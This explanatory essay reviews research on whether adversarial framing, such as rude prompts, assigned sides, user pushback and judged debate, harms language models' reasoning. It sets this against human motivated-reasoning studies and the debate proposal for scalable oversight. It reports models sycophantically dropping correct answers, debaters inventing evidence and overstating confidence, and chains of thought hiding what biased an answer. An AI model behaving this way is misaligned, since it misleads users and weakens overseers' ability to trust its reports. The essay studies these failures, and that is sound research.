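# Does an adversarial conversational stance degrade a model's reasoning accuracy?

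## What counts as an adversarial stance, and whose accuracy it could change

A large language model is a program that answers questions by generating text, and its answers change with the wording of the request. An adversarial stance frames the request as a dispute in which the model must defend a position, attack someone else's, or answer a person who disputes what it said. Whether this makes its reasoning less accurate matters to anyone who argues with a chatbot. It matters more for scalable oversight, the search for methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably check a more capable AI system, because one such method, debate, has two models argue against each other before a judge.

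### One question, five framings

The number 221 is not prime, since 13 × 17 = 221, but a hasty check could miss this because none of 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11 divides it.

A user can ask a model neutrally whether 221 is prime. The user can also ask rudely. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, put openings such as "If you're not completely clueless, answer this" before exam questions. The user can assign a side by telling the model to argue that 221 is prime, whether or not it would have answered that way. Or the user can ask neutrally, receive the answer "no", and dispute it. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined a test whose mildest challenge begins "I think you are wrong are you sure?" Finally, the user can set up a contest between two models, one arguing that 221 is prime and the other that it is not, with each instructed to win.

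Used loosely, "adversarial prompting" covers every case here except the neutral question, but the task differs from case to case. An insult adds no information about 221 and leaves the task unchanged. Assigning the model a side fixes its conclusion before it starts reasoning. A challenge comes after the model has answered and is weak evidence that the answer is wrong, so it would be sensible to check again. A contest adds another party's arguments, which may include facts the first model missed.

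The measured effects differ too. Dobariya and Kumar put 570 questions to four models in seven tones. ChatGPT-5-nano fell from 82.4% correct in the neutral tone to 71.2% when threatened, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 89.4% to 90.7%. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested other models, which scored lower with very rude prompts than with neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons.

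Even the term "challenge" covers several different treatments. Gupta and colleagues compared challenges that name an alternative answer with challenges that only express doubt. Naming an alternative raised the share of replies that matched the user's assertion by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found something similar across ten models, using short moral scenarios. Some follow-up lines stated the opposite verdict as the user's opinion, and others disputed the model's verdict without offering another. The models' rankings under the two kinds of line were almost unrelated (the average correlation was −0.01). GPT-5-mini's verdicts moved by 38.1 points under a fairly confident opinion and by 4.7 under a hedged dispute. Insults moved verdicts least. A result for one framing is therefore weak evidence about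 another until someone has tested both.

### Why a model might give way

Developers usually train a language model in at least three stages. The model first learns to predict the next fragment of an enormous body of text. It then learns from curated examples of requests paired with good responses. In the third stage, people or other models compare pairs of responses, and training pushes the model towards the kind the raters preferred.

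Pleasing and answering can come apart. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to at the expense of accuracy, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the third stage strengthens it. Suppose a user holds a false belief. For a small amount of training pressure β, the change in how often the model endorses that belief is roughly

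β × Cov(agreement, reward),

where the reward is a score learned from the raters' comparisons and the covariance runs over the responses the model would have given before this stage. If a response either agrees or does not, the covariance is positive exactly when agreeing responses earn more on average than correcting ones. Raters who like agreement can produce that gap without intending to.

It is less clear how much of the sycophancy in finished models comes from this mechanism. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models after each stage of training, on three measures of sycophancy. By the end of the second stage, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. I think the two papers are compatible, because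 the derivation describes what a biased reward does to an existing tendency, not where that tendency came from. But the tested models have only three to eight billion parameters, and larger ones may differ.

A model can change its answer to agree with the user or because it has reconsidered the problem, and the new answer alone does not show which. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, though some products hide it from the user. Reading it may not reveal why the answer changed, because a chain of thought can omit factors that biased the answer, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) also found gaps between the confidence in models' private reasoning and the confidence they stated publicly.

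### How the contests run

In judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a separate judge, a person or another model, decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical version. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 received a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, such as supersonic aircraft policy in the 1970s. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. Both wrote at the same time, seeing only earlier rounds, and then the judge read the transcript and chose a statement. The simultaneous turns matter because judges favour whoever speaks second when that debater can read the other's speech first, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) had found.

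Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer, the judge may question it, and no opponent argues back. In the common version, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and Zhang and colleagues point out that judges in those experiments did worse under consultancy than under debate. Part of debate's advantage could therefore come from making consultants defend wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the consultant argue for its own answer. Its form of debate adds a critic, a second model that assesses the proposed answer before the judge decides. The critic is free to agree with the answer, in which case the exchange is hardly adversarial.

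Multi-agent debate has little in common with judged debate except the name. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026), three copies of a model first answered a multiple-choice question independently. In each of three rounds, every copy then saw all the current answers and could revise its own. The majority answer at the end was the group's answer. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) describes the same procedure. It has no judge and no assigned sides, and the copies oppose each other only if they happen to disagree.

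Researchers can also write the rivalry into the instructions. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of debate protocol. In competitive protocols, each model tries to win the judge over to its position. Consensus protocols push the models towards agreement. In collaborative protocols, the models supply each other's missing evidence and concede good points. The claim that "debate improves accuracy" could refer to any of these.

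### Four things to measure

Suppose we tell model A to argue that 221 is prime, model B has answered that it is not, and a judge is listening. Four things could become more or less accurate.

Finding out A's own answer, the one it would give if asked plainly, takes a separate test. In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues asked each model 300 contested moral and opinion questions five times each before any debate, and took its most frequent response to each question as its position. They discarded every question on which rewording changed a model's response, which left 145. Models then persuaded the judge more often when they argued for their earlier position, but in direct comparisons another model rated their arguments against that position as better made. The quality of a model's argument is therefore a poor guide to what the model would otherwise have answered.

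Accuracy can also mean whether A's statements are true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the set-ups that persuaded people most produced 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, against an average of 5.6, and 29.7% of those claims were inaccurate. These figures measure only the accuracy of what the models said. A model that uses a false statistic to argue for one side may still give the right figure when a user asks neutrally.

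The accuracy of B's final answer, after A has attacked it, and the accuracy of the judge's verdict are two more separate outcomes. In the 2026 debates, one side always defended a falsehood, so much of what the judges read was wrong by design. Human judges still went from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it. The starting figure was low because the study was designed so that about half of them began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Under consultancy, they stayed near 50%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the debaters in both cases, so the difference most likely came from the judge.

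Elasky and colleagues most clearly separate the proposer's accuracy from the judge's. The proposer commits to an answer before anyone argues, so argument cannot change the proposer's accuracy. The judge still got better at sorting right answers from wrong ones in three of five model pairings. But Chen and colleagues found that competitive debaters invented evidence and overstated their confidence, and that the judge became worse at detecting errors than a single model working alone.

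### Counting changes of mind

For the model under challenge, the obvious statistic is the flip rate, the share of answers that change. It mixes two opposite events. A corrupting flip turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and a corrective flip turns a wrong answer into a correct one. (Other authors write "regressive" and "progressive", or "collapse" and "correction".)

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. In one run, the user then disputes every answer. In another run, starting from the same answers, the user neutrally asks the model to answer again.

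| Invented example | Right at first | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User disputes the answer | 80 | 20 | 8 | 68 | 28% |
| User neutrally asks again | 80 | 4 | 4 | 80 | 8% |

The effect of the dispute is the difference between the two final scores, a fall of 12 points. This can't be calculated from the 28% flip rate alone, because a model that lost 8 right answers and corrected all 20 wrong ones would have the same flip rate but finish with 92 right.

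Dividing by the number of answers at risk is more informative. The dispute overturned 20 of 80 right answers (25%) and 8 of 20 wrong ones (40%), so the model changed wrong answers at a higher rate. But the neutral request already overturned 5% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so the dispute added 20 points to both rates. Accuracy fell only because there were four times as many right answers to overturn. Had the model begun with 20 right and 80 wrong, the same dispute would have *raised* its score by 12 points relative to the neutral request. A study can therefore find that challenges reduce accuracy on easy questions or improve it on hard ones, even if the model behaves the same way in both cases.

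Real results show the same masking. One of the panels that Li and colleagues tested, three copies of GLM-4.6, began with 152 correct majority answers out of 200. During discussion, the panel lost 6 of these and corrected 5 others, so its accuracy only fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but the Llama panel lost 8.46% of its correct majorities and the Sonnet panel lost 2.15%.

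Under pushback, models sometimes switch from right answers to wrong ones at a much higher rate than from wrong to right. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models switched from right to wrong 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, and from wrong to right only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. Some of this kind of gap is expected when a question has more than two possible answers, because a model that abandons a wrong answer can switch to another wrong one.

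The neutral repeat matters as much as the direction of the change, because a model may change its answer even when nobody challenges it. Huang and Zhang replay each conversation with only the challenging line deleted, and on some long arithmetic problems Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed up to 26% of its answers. When challenged on arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to redo the sum. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under four of six civil challenges, and it gave up wrong answers much more often than right ones. Under the same challenges, Haiku mostly changed its answers without written work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

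Challenges can also change the verdicts of models acting as judges. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine models on cases chosen because verdicts were likely to be uncertain. Trivial changes, such as repeating the request, altered 2% to 9% of verdicts. Scripted challenges altered 25% to 71%, and most of those changes made the verdict worse.

The content of the challenge also matters. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes a model that drops a correct answer under pushback containing no new information from one that corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. Training a model never to change its answers under challenge would prevent those corrections as well as the unwarranted reversals.

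### Three views

One view is that arguing to win distorts a model's reasoning, much as wanting a particular conclusion distorts people's (motivated reasoning). A second is that opposition improves reasoning, because an opponent has reason to expose errors that a lone reasoner would leave uncorrected. This is roughly the hope behind debate. A third is that the hostile or contested framing itself matters little, and the changes come from whatever accompanies it, such as new information, a named alternative, or a second chance to answer.

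## The case that arguing to win makes reasoning worse

The view that arguing to win distorts reasoning comes from research on people, which is still the source of most of the evidence. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, gave the standard account of how people's wishes can bias their conclusions without their noticing. Other researchers randomly assigned people a side and measured the effect on their beliefs, a setup close to that of a debate protocol for language models.

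### How a goal can steer reasoning

A person reasoning about a problem may have an accuracy goal, which is to find the right answer, or a directional goal, which is to reach a particular answer. Kunda argued that both goals affect reasoning by influencing which beliefs and rules of inference the person brings to the problem. An accuracy goal makes people more likely to use those they consider most appropriate, while a directional goal makes them more likely to use those that seem likeliest to yield the conclusion they want.

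Some evidence on accuracy goals counts against the idea that argument itself harms reasoning. In several experiments that Kunda reviewed, people reasoned more carefully when they expected to justify their judgments to others. Tetlock, for instance, gave people the evidence in a simulated murder trial. Those told beforehand that they would have to defend their verdicts were less swayed by whatever they read first, but being told after reading the evidence didn't help. Expecting to justify a judgment can also backfire. In another experiment, it led people to let irrelevant details weaken their predictions. Still, the prospect of facing a critic can improve reasoning when nobody has fixed the conclusion in advance.

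On Kunda's account, people with a directional goal try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they can build one. They search memory for supporting facts and may combine what they find into new theories. They don't notice that the search is lopsided, so the result feels objective. In one experiment, researchers led some students to believe that introversion was desirable and others to believe that extraversion was. The first group produced more memories of being introverted than the second did, and produced them sooner.

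Directional goals can also lead people to scrutinize evidence unevenly. A reader may hunt for flaws in an unwelcome study and overlook the same flaws in a welcome one. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a review by Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), attributes negotiators' bias to this sort of selective evaluation.

This effect is limited by what people can justify. Kunda cites an experiment in which people endorsed a law restricting free speech. Afterwards they opposed the law less than a comparison group did, but they still opposed it. The theory therefore predicts that beliefs will shift rather than reverse, and that they will shift more when the evidence is ambiguous.

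### Giving people a side at random

Lawyers tend to think well of their own cases, but that may be because they have some choice about which cases to take and choose ones they already favor. Randomly assigning people to sides rules out this explanation, because if the two groups start out alike and end up with different beliefs, the role must have caused the difference.

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995). Pairs of people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Each person privately stated what a neutral party would consider a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and delay cost them both money. If they failed, the judge's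 actual award of $30,560 applied, and both paid further costs.

Half the pairs learned who was plaintiff and who was defendant before they read the testimony. The other half read it and made both judgments first, then learned their roles just before negotiating. Knowing the roles in advance made settlement less likely. It also widened the gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award by roughly $25,000, according to figures that Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele later compiled for their own study of debaters. Everyone knew their role by the time bargaining began, so having a side to argue for can't by itself explain the difference in settlements. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) gives the hypothesis behind the design, which is that processing information in a biased way is easier than changing an unbiased estimate once it exists.

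The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles before reading. But the effect was much smaller, and one of their statistical analyses favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still counted the replication as a success. In their data, how people weighed the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for the whole effect of role on settlement, which fits the idea of uneven scrutiny.

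Warning people about the bias seems to do little. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that warnings had changed neither the size of the bias nor the settlement rate. People expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Having people list the weaknesses of their own case worked much better. Among 49 pairs of business students using the same lawsuit, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by an average of $21,783 without the exercise and $4,676 with it. The share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

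Law students appear to become biased towards the side they are assigned to argue, even though they learn to see both sides of an argument. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) studied 391 students in a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. The case turned on a question of law, so the students had no disputed testimony to interpret. In most classes, they predicted the outcome after at most 40 minutes. Over half of those assigned to the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those assigned to the respondent. Students playing judges fell in between. Reminding some of the students, just before they answered, to respond as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

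The reminder came after the students had read and argued the case, so it may have come too late, as in Tetlock's experiments. But an earlier instruction doesn't reliably work either. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes a study in which people investigated a cheating allegation for either the university or the student. The researchers told them to be fair and objective, but their judgments still leaned towards their assigned side.

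### What happens to practised debaters

Competitive debaters are a closer match than negotiators for a model that has only been told to argue, because negotiators profit from their side's success. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments where the organisers assign sides at random. Across the tournaments, the debaters argued 19 motions. They had 15 minutes to prepare for each and could not look anything up.

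Just before each debate, the debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area. The answers could be checked, and accurate estimates improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize. Debaters still rated statements that helped the motion about 7 percentage points more likely to be true when they were arguing for it than when they were arguing against it. They also thought their side about 6 points more likely to win in the other rooms, where their own skill could make no difference.

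After an hour of hearing the opposing case, the gap on facts had gone from about 7 points to 5, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and the gap in confidence had grown slightly. The debaters seem to have listened, because at the online tournaments they could list more arguments for the other side afterwards (3.5 on average, up from 2.8). The next day, the gap on facts was still about 80% of its size after the debate. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect.

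Schwardmann and colleagues also compared the debaters with the tournament's adjudicators, who answered the same questions but had no side to argue. The adjudicators' answers gave them a 69.3% chance of the prize, against about 65.5% for the debaters. This comparison comes closest to a direct measure of lost accuracy, but the adjudicators were not randomly assigned to their role, and they are experienced judges of argument. The loss is also small. Averaged over the study's three main measures, the effect on debaters was about a fifth of the average in the laboratory studies they reviewed.

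Experience halved the distortion in debaters' factual beliefs but did not reduce the distortion in their confidence. That confidence may even help an advocate, since debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored higher. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which people who learned they could earn money by persuading others became more confident about how well they had done on an intellectual test. Higher confidence made people more persuasive, so rewarding them for winning may also reward overconfidence.

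### Arguing to persuade and arguing to agree

These experiments all varied which side a person was on. Others kept the disagreement and varied the purpose of the discussion. Felton, Garcia-Mila and Gilabert (2009), in *Deliberation versus Dispute*, studied about a hundred twelve-year-olds in a Spanish school over eight science lessons on energy and climate. They paired students who really disagreed about questions such as whether to build wind farms. One group had to convince their partners, another had to reach a consensus with them, and a third studied the same material for the same time without discussing it.

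The design is based on the idea that a person's goal limits how they can respond to a good objection. Someone trying to reach agreement can dismiss the objection, deflect it by turning to another point, adjust their position to account for it, or give up the position, but someone trying to persuade can only dismiss or deflect it.

At the end, all the students took the same knowledge test and wrote an essay recommending an energy plan, with instructions to give the advantages and disadvantages of each source. Both scores are out of 10.

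| Group | Knowledge, before | Knowledge, after | Argument quality, before | Argument quality, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to persuade | 1.5 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Told to reach consensus | 1.7 | 6.7 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| No discussion | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

Students trying to reach consensus wrote significantly better arguments than students trying to persuade. In the consensus group, 22 of 34 students acknowledged limitations of their own proposal, compared with 12 of 31 in the persuasion group. In conversation, the students trying to persuade made about twice as many bare assertions, such as "I'm right" and "no way". *The Effect of Argumentative Task Goal on the Quality of Argumentative Discourse*, by Garcia-Mila, Gilabert and colleagues, compared 31 pairs told to persuade with 34 told to agree. The pairs told to agree scored higher on five of the six forms of argument that included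 a rebuttal.

The study supports a narrower claim than the one it is sometimes cited for. Students who argued to persuade did worse than students who argued to agree, but they scored higher on both measures than students who had no discussion, though not significantly. If working alone is the neutral baseline, the study gives no evidence that arguing to persuade did harm. It suggests that students gained less from talking to someone who disagreed when they were trying to persuade than when they were trying to agree.

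It's also unclear whether the goal changed what the students understood or only what they wrote. Felton and colleagues mention a proposal by Nussbaum and Kardash that people trying to persuade leave out counterarguments for fear of weakening their case. A writer could use that tactic and still hold a balanced view. The knowledge test was meant to separate the two possibilities, since a student who had never taken in the opposing evidence shouldn't be able to recall it. But the difference in knowledge between the two discussion groups was not statistically significant. The random-side experiments are stronger evidence on this question because they paid people for accurate private answers, which left much less reason to pretend.

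### How much of the bias is motivated

Kunda opened with the main objection to her own theory, which is that people may draw self-serving conclusions because their existing beliefs make those conclusions plausible. If so, motivation isn't needed to explain them. Critics had used this argument since the 1970s to reinterpret most of the evidence for motivated reasoning.

A simple calculation shows how far the objection reaches. Suppose half of all studies are sound and report the truth, and the other half are worthless and report either result with equal probability. A study then reports that some policy works. For a reader who previously gave the policy a probability *p* of working, the probability that the study is sound becomes

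*p* / (*p* + 0.5).

A reader who began at 90% should now think the study 64% likely to be sound. One who began at 10% should put it at 17%. Each is being perfectly reasonable, yet they disagree sharply about the quality of the same study, and to an observer the sceptic looks like someone dismissing unwelcome evidence. (Both should still move *towards* the finding, to about 96% and 25%.)

The objection is strongest against studies that compare people who already disagree. In the classic example, which Felton and colleagues summarise, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave people mixed evidence on a controversial topic, and the participants came to favour the evidence for their initial view. Some of that favouritism could have been a reasonable use of prior beliefs.

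*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic, 2017) tested motivated numeracy, the claim that people who are good with numbers use the skill to defend their politics. The study gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while among those who did not use it 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the users improved, against 84% of the others, but the cream looks effective at a glance because 223 is the biggest number. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. More numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun problem they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the gap between political camps was widest among the most numerate.

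The finding that numeracy widens the gap has not held up well. If it were solid, it would suggest that more capable reasoners are more biased, which would be bad news for the oversight of strong models. But a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) found no clear evidence of the effect, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US sample. Even the original result could have arisen without political motive, because liberals and conservatives expect different things of a gun ban, and anyone who gets a surprising answer has good reason to check the sum again. Experience also reduced the debaters' bias on facts, which is further evidence against the idea that better reasoners are more biased.

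Random assignment largely answers the objection about prior beliefs, because the two sides begin with the same beliefs on average. Spamann notes that no single prediction can be called biased, because nobody knows the true chance that a petitioner would win. But there is only one true chance, so if the predictions depend systematically on a randomly assigned role, some of them must be wrong.

Random assignment doesn't show whether the cause is a motive. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" because the distortion persists after people leave the role, when they no longer have anything to gain from it. Schwardmann and colleagues found that part of the effect came from lopsided preparation. Debaters had thought of more arguments for their own side and apparently failed to allow for having looked for them, a mistake a person could make without wanting their side to be right.

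### Why it might carry over to models

That last possibility matters for language models. It's hard to say whether a model can want a conclusion, but it can certainly produce more arguments for one side than for the other. If lopsided preparation is enough to distort a judgment, we can extend the argument from people to models without assuming that models have motives.

A lot of the text that models learn from is advocacy, such as legal briefs, campaign speeches, opinion columns and forum quarrels. Writers of such text usually follow a stated position with reasons for it and rarely make concessions. A model told to defend a position would tend to write the same way. It also generates each piece of text based on what came before, including its own reasoning, so if it has written ten points in favour of an answer, it bases its verdict partly on those points.

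Training for approval could strengthen the tendency. If raters prefer confident and persuasive responses, or if a user asks for a forceful case and rewards it, the response that wins approval may be less balanced than the evidence. But seeking approval can also lead to sycophancy, the opposite of stubbornness. The prediction of stubbornness therefore applies to a model told to win against an opponent, not to one whose user disputes an answer it gave neutrally.

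Three predictions follow from the argument for a model with an assigned side. One is that the model should defend its position stubbornly. After a sound rebuttal, it should switch to the correct answer less often if it was told to defend a wrong answer than if it was only shown that answer and asked to assess it. Both conditions must use the same wrong answer and the same rebuttal, or differences in difficulty could be mistaken for an effect of the role.

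If the model reasons like the debaters, it should also select evidence that supports the side it argued. Researchers can test this by asking it a neutral question after the speech, in the same conversation, about facts that help one side or the other, and checking whether its answers lean towards its own side. The speech itself shows very little, because the model was instructed to be one-sided. Putting the same question to a fresh copy that never had a role gives a cleaner baseline than the adjudicators provided.

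Finally, a model that argues to win should be too confident in its own side. Suppose one copy of a model argues that 221 is prime, another argues that it isn't, and each then privately gives the probability that its own side is right. If both give 70%, the total is 140%, so at least one must be overconfident. As with Spamann's students, we can tell this without knowing whether 221 is prime.

The human experiments suggest further tests for models. A model that reads the evidence and commits to an estimate before it learns which side it will argue should be less biased than one that learns its side first. Reminding the model to be neutral should do little, but asking it to list the weaknesses of its own case should help. All of these effects should be small where the evidence is decisive. For example, it is hard to argue that 221 is prime after multiplying 13 by 17.

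## The case that opposition makes reasoning better

The case for debate rests on each side's incentive to find errors in the other's claims. Someone arguing against the claim that 221 is prime, for example, has a reason to look for its factors. Supporters of debate can accept that each arguer is biased, as long as a judge who hears both sides ends up closer to the truth. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes this argument for AI systems, and psychologists have made a similar one about people.

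### How the game should reward honesty

In the original proposal, two models debate and a person judges which one gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each model for winning, and because only one can win, neither benefits from ignoring the other's errors.

Unlike the debaters in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the models choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Users don't need to run a debate after training, because the aim is a model whose first answer they can trust.

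This argument depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others. It is plausible because a liar has to support a false answer with further statements, at least one of which is false, and the opponent needs to expose only one false statement. The liar must then defend that statement with a more specific one, and so on until they reach one the judge can check.

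Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose one debater, Alice, mistakes 221 for a prime and claims that there are three primes from 209 to 224, when there are only two (211 and 223). She must then give a count for each half of the range, and because the counts must add up to three, at least one is wrong. The other debater, Bob, picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half again, and they continue.

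| Range in dispute | Alice's count of primes | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 209 to 224 | 3 | 2 |
| 217 to 224 | 2 | 1 |
| 221 to 224 | 2 | 1 |
| 221 to 222 | 1 | 0 |
| 221 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check whether 221 is prime. Doubling the range adds one step, so a dispute over about a billion numbers would take 30.

Under the debate rules, unlike in ordinary discussion, a debater who switches to a better answer can still lose. Suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday, Bob recommends Bali, and Alice then changes her mind and says Hawaii. Bob should win, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues accept this because their interest is in fully trained debaters, who would open with their best argument. But models that have only been told to debate would also lose by conceding, which is the pressure described in the motivated-reasoning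 view.

### What the theorem proves

Computer scientists call an amount of work polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, and they treat this as a rough stand-in for "feasible". A judge who can do only polynomial work can answer some questions alone. With one model supplying a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Debate goes further, because Bob can attack whatever Alice supplies. Alice can force a win if

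∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1,

that is, if she has an opening statement x₁ such that for every reply x₂ she has an answer x₃, and so on, until the judge H accepts her side of question q.

Irving and colleagues prove that a game like this, with a polynomial number of turns, can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the set of problems a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. One example is finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

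The theorem assumes that both debaters always find their best statement, however much computation that takes, and that the judge applies a fixed rule without mistakes. No real model performs like that, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. The theorem shows that a weak judge doesn't necessarily limit what debate can settle, but it doesn't cover the case where Bob can't tell which half of Alice's claim is false.

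### Why people need opponents

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, propose that human reasoning evolved mainly for argument. Speakers use it to find reasons that will persuade others, and listeners use it to avoid being misled. This argumentative theory predicts that people will be biased when they produce arguments, because arguments for the other side don't help them persuade, and more objective when they evaluate someone else's arguments.

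Some of the evidence comes from Wason's selection task, a reasoning puzzle. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, which can't break it. Only about 10% of people get the answer right alone, but the figure reached 80% in the group experiments that Mercier and Sperber cite, including one by Moshman and Geil (1998).

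Discussion seems to have done more than spread an answer that one member already had. A group is more likely than one person to include someone who can solve the puzzle, but if five people each have a 10% chance, at least one of them will solve it only 41% of the time. Transcripts also show that most people gave up their first answer only after others had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong.

These groups were trying to solve a problem together, so their success doesn't show that arguing to *win* helps. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, used the same task but replaced discussion with competitive auctions in which people's interests could conflict. People learned as much as they did in cooperative groups. The researchers credit pooled information and feedback from payoffs, but a debate over a question nobody can answer has no such feedback.

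Mercier and Sperber describe another study that comes closer to opposition, in which Dawson and colleagues gave people selection tasks where the rule was a stereotype about a group. When the stereotype was negative, more than 50% of the people who belonged to the group chose the right cards, compared with fewer than 20% in every other condition. Wanting a particular conclusion improved their reasoning here because it led them to look for the card that could refute the rule.

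Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested whether people are stricter with other people's arguments by presenting participants' own arguments as someone else's. In the first experiment, 237 people solved five short logic problems and explained their answers. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant. On one problem, the reminder instead showed an answer the person had never given, and the answer and argument attributed to the other participant were the person's own.

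About half the participants (53%) said they had noticed, and the researchers excluded them. The others rejected 56% of their own arguments, including 66% of those for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones. A second experiment, with 174 people, gave nearly the same results (58% overall, 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones). In that experiment, people also gave a quick answer before writing an argument for it. Writing the argument didn't help them find their mistakes, since they changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

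The gap of about 25 points between the two rejection rates is the best evidence here, because the overall rates may partly reflect a habit of sticking with whatever answer people believe they gave. The same habit could explain most of the gain in accuracy, so that gain is weak evidence. In the first experiment, the share of right answers on the switched problem rose from 41% to 62%, but it would have risen to 59% if everyone had simply kept the answer the researchers attributed to them. These stricter readers also rejected about four in ten of their own sound arguments.

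The judge's trust in the debaters may also matter less than one would expect. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report an experiment in which people gave similar ratings to equally strong arguments from trusted and distrusted sources.

Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, replied that even if reasoning evolved for argument, people now use it for other things too. The case for debate depends only on the asymmetry between producing arguments and evaluating them, not on why reasoning evolved.

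### Two biased advocates and one judge

Mercier and Sperber describe the bias as part of an efficient division of labour. Suppose ten facts bear on a question, six favouring the right answer and four the wrong one, and each person has time to find five. Two impartial researchers would duplicate some of each other's work and find seven or eight between them on average. Two advocates who each search for one side would find nine, five for the right answer and four for the wrong one. Each advocate has a lopsided picture, but a judge who hears both sees all nine facts.

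Now suppose the advocate for the right answer is weaker and finds only three facts. The judge then sees four facts for the wrong answer and three for the right one. Irving and colleagues therefore want debaters of roughly equal strength, which developers can get by having one model play both sides.

So an advocate's bias can make them a poor source of advice without harming the judge's decision. The debaters studied by Schwardmann and colleagues kept most of their bias after an hour of opposition, but that is a failure of debate only if the bias affects the verdict.

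But Mercier and Sperber expect the division of labour to work only among people who share an interest in the truth even though they disagree. A model rewarded only for winning doesn't meet this condition, so the benefit depends on whether its opponent can keep it from winning by lying.

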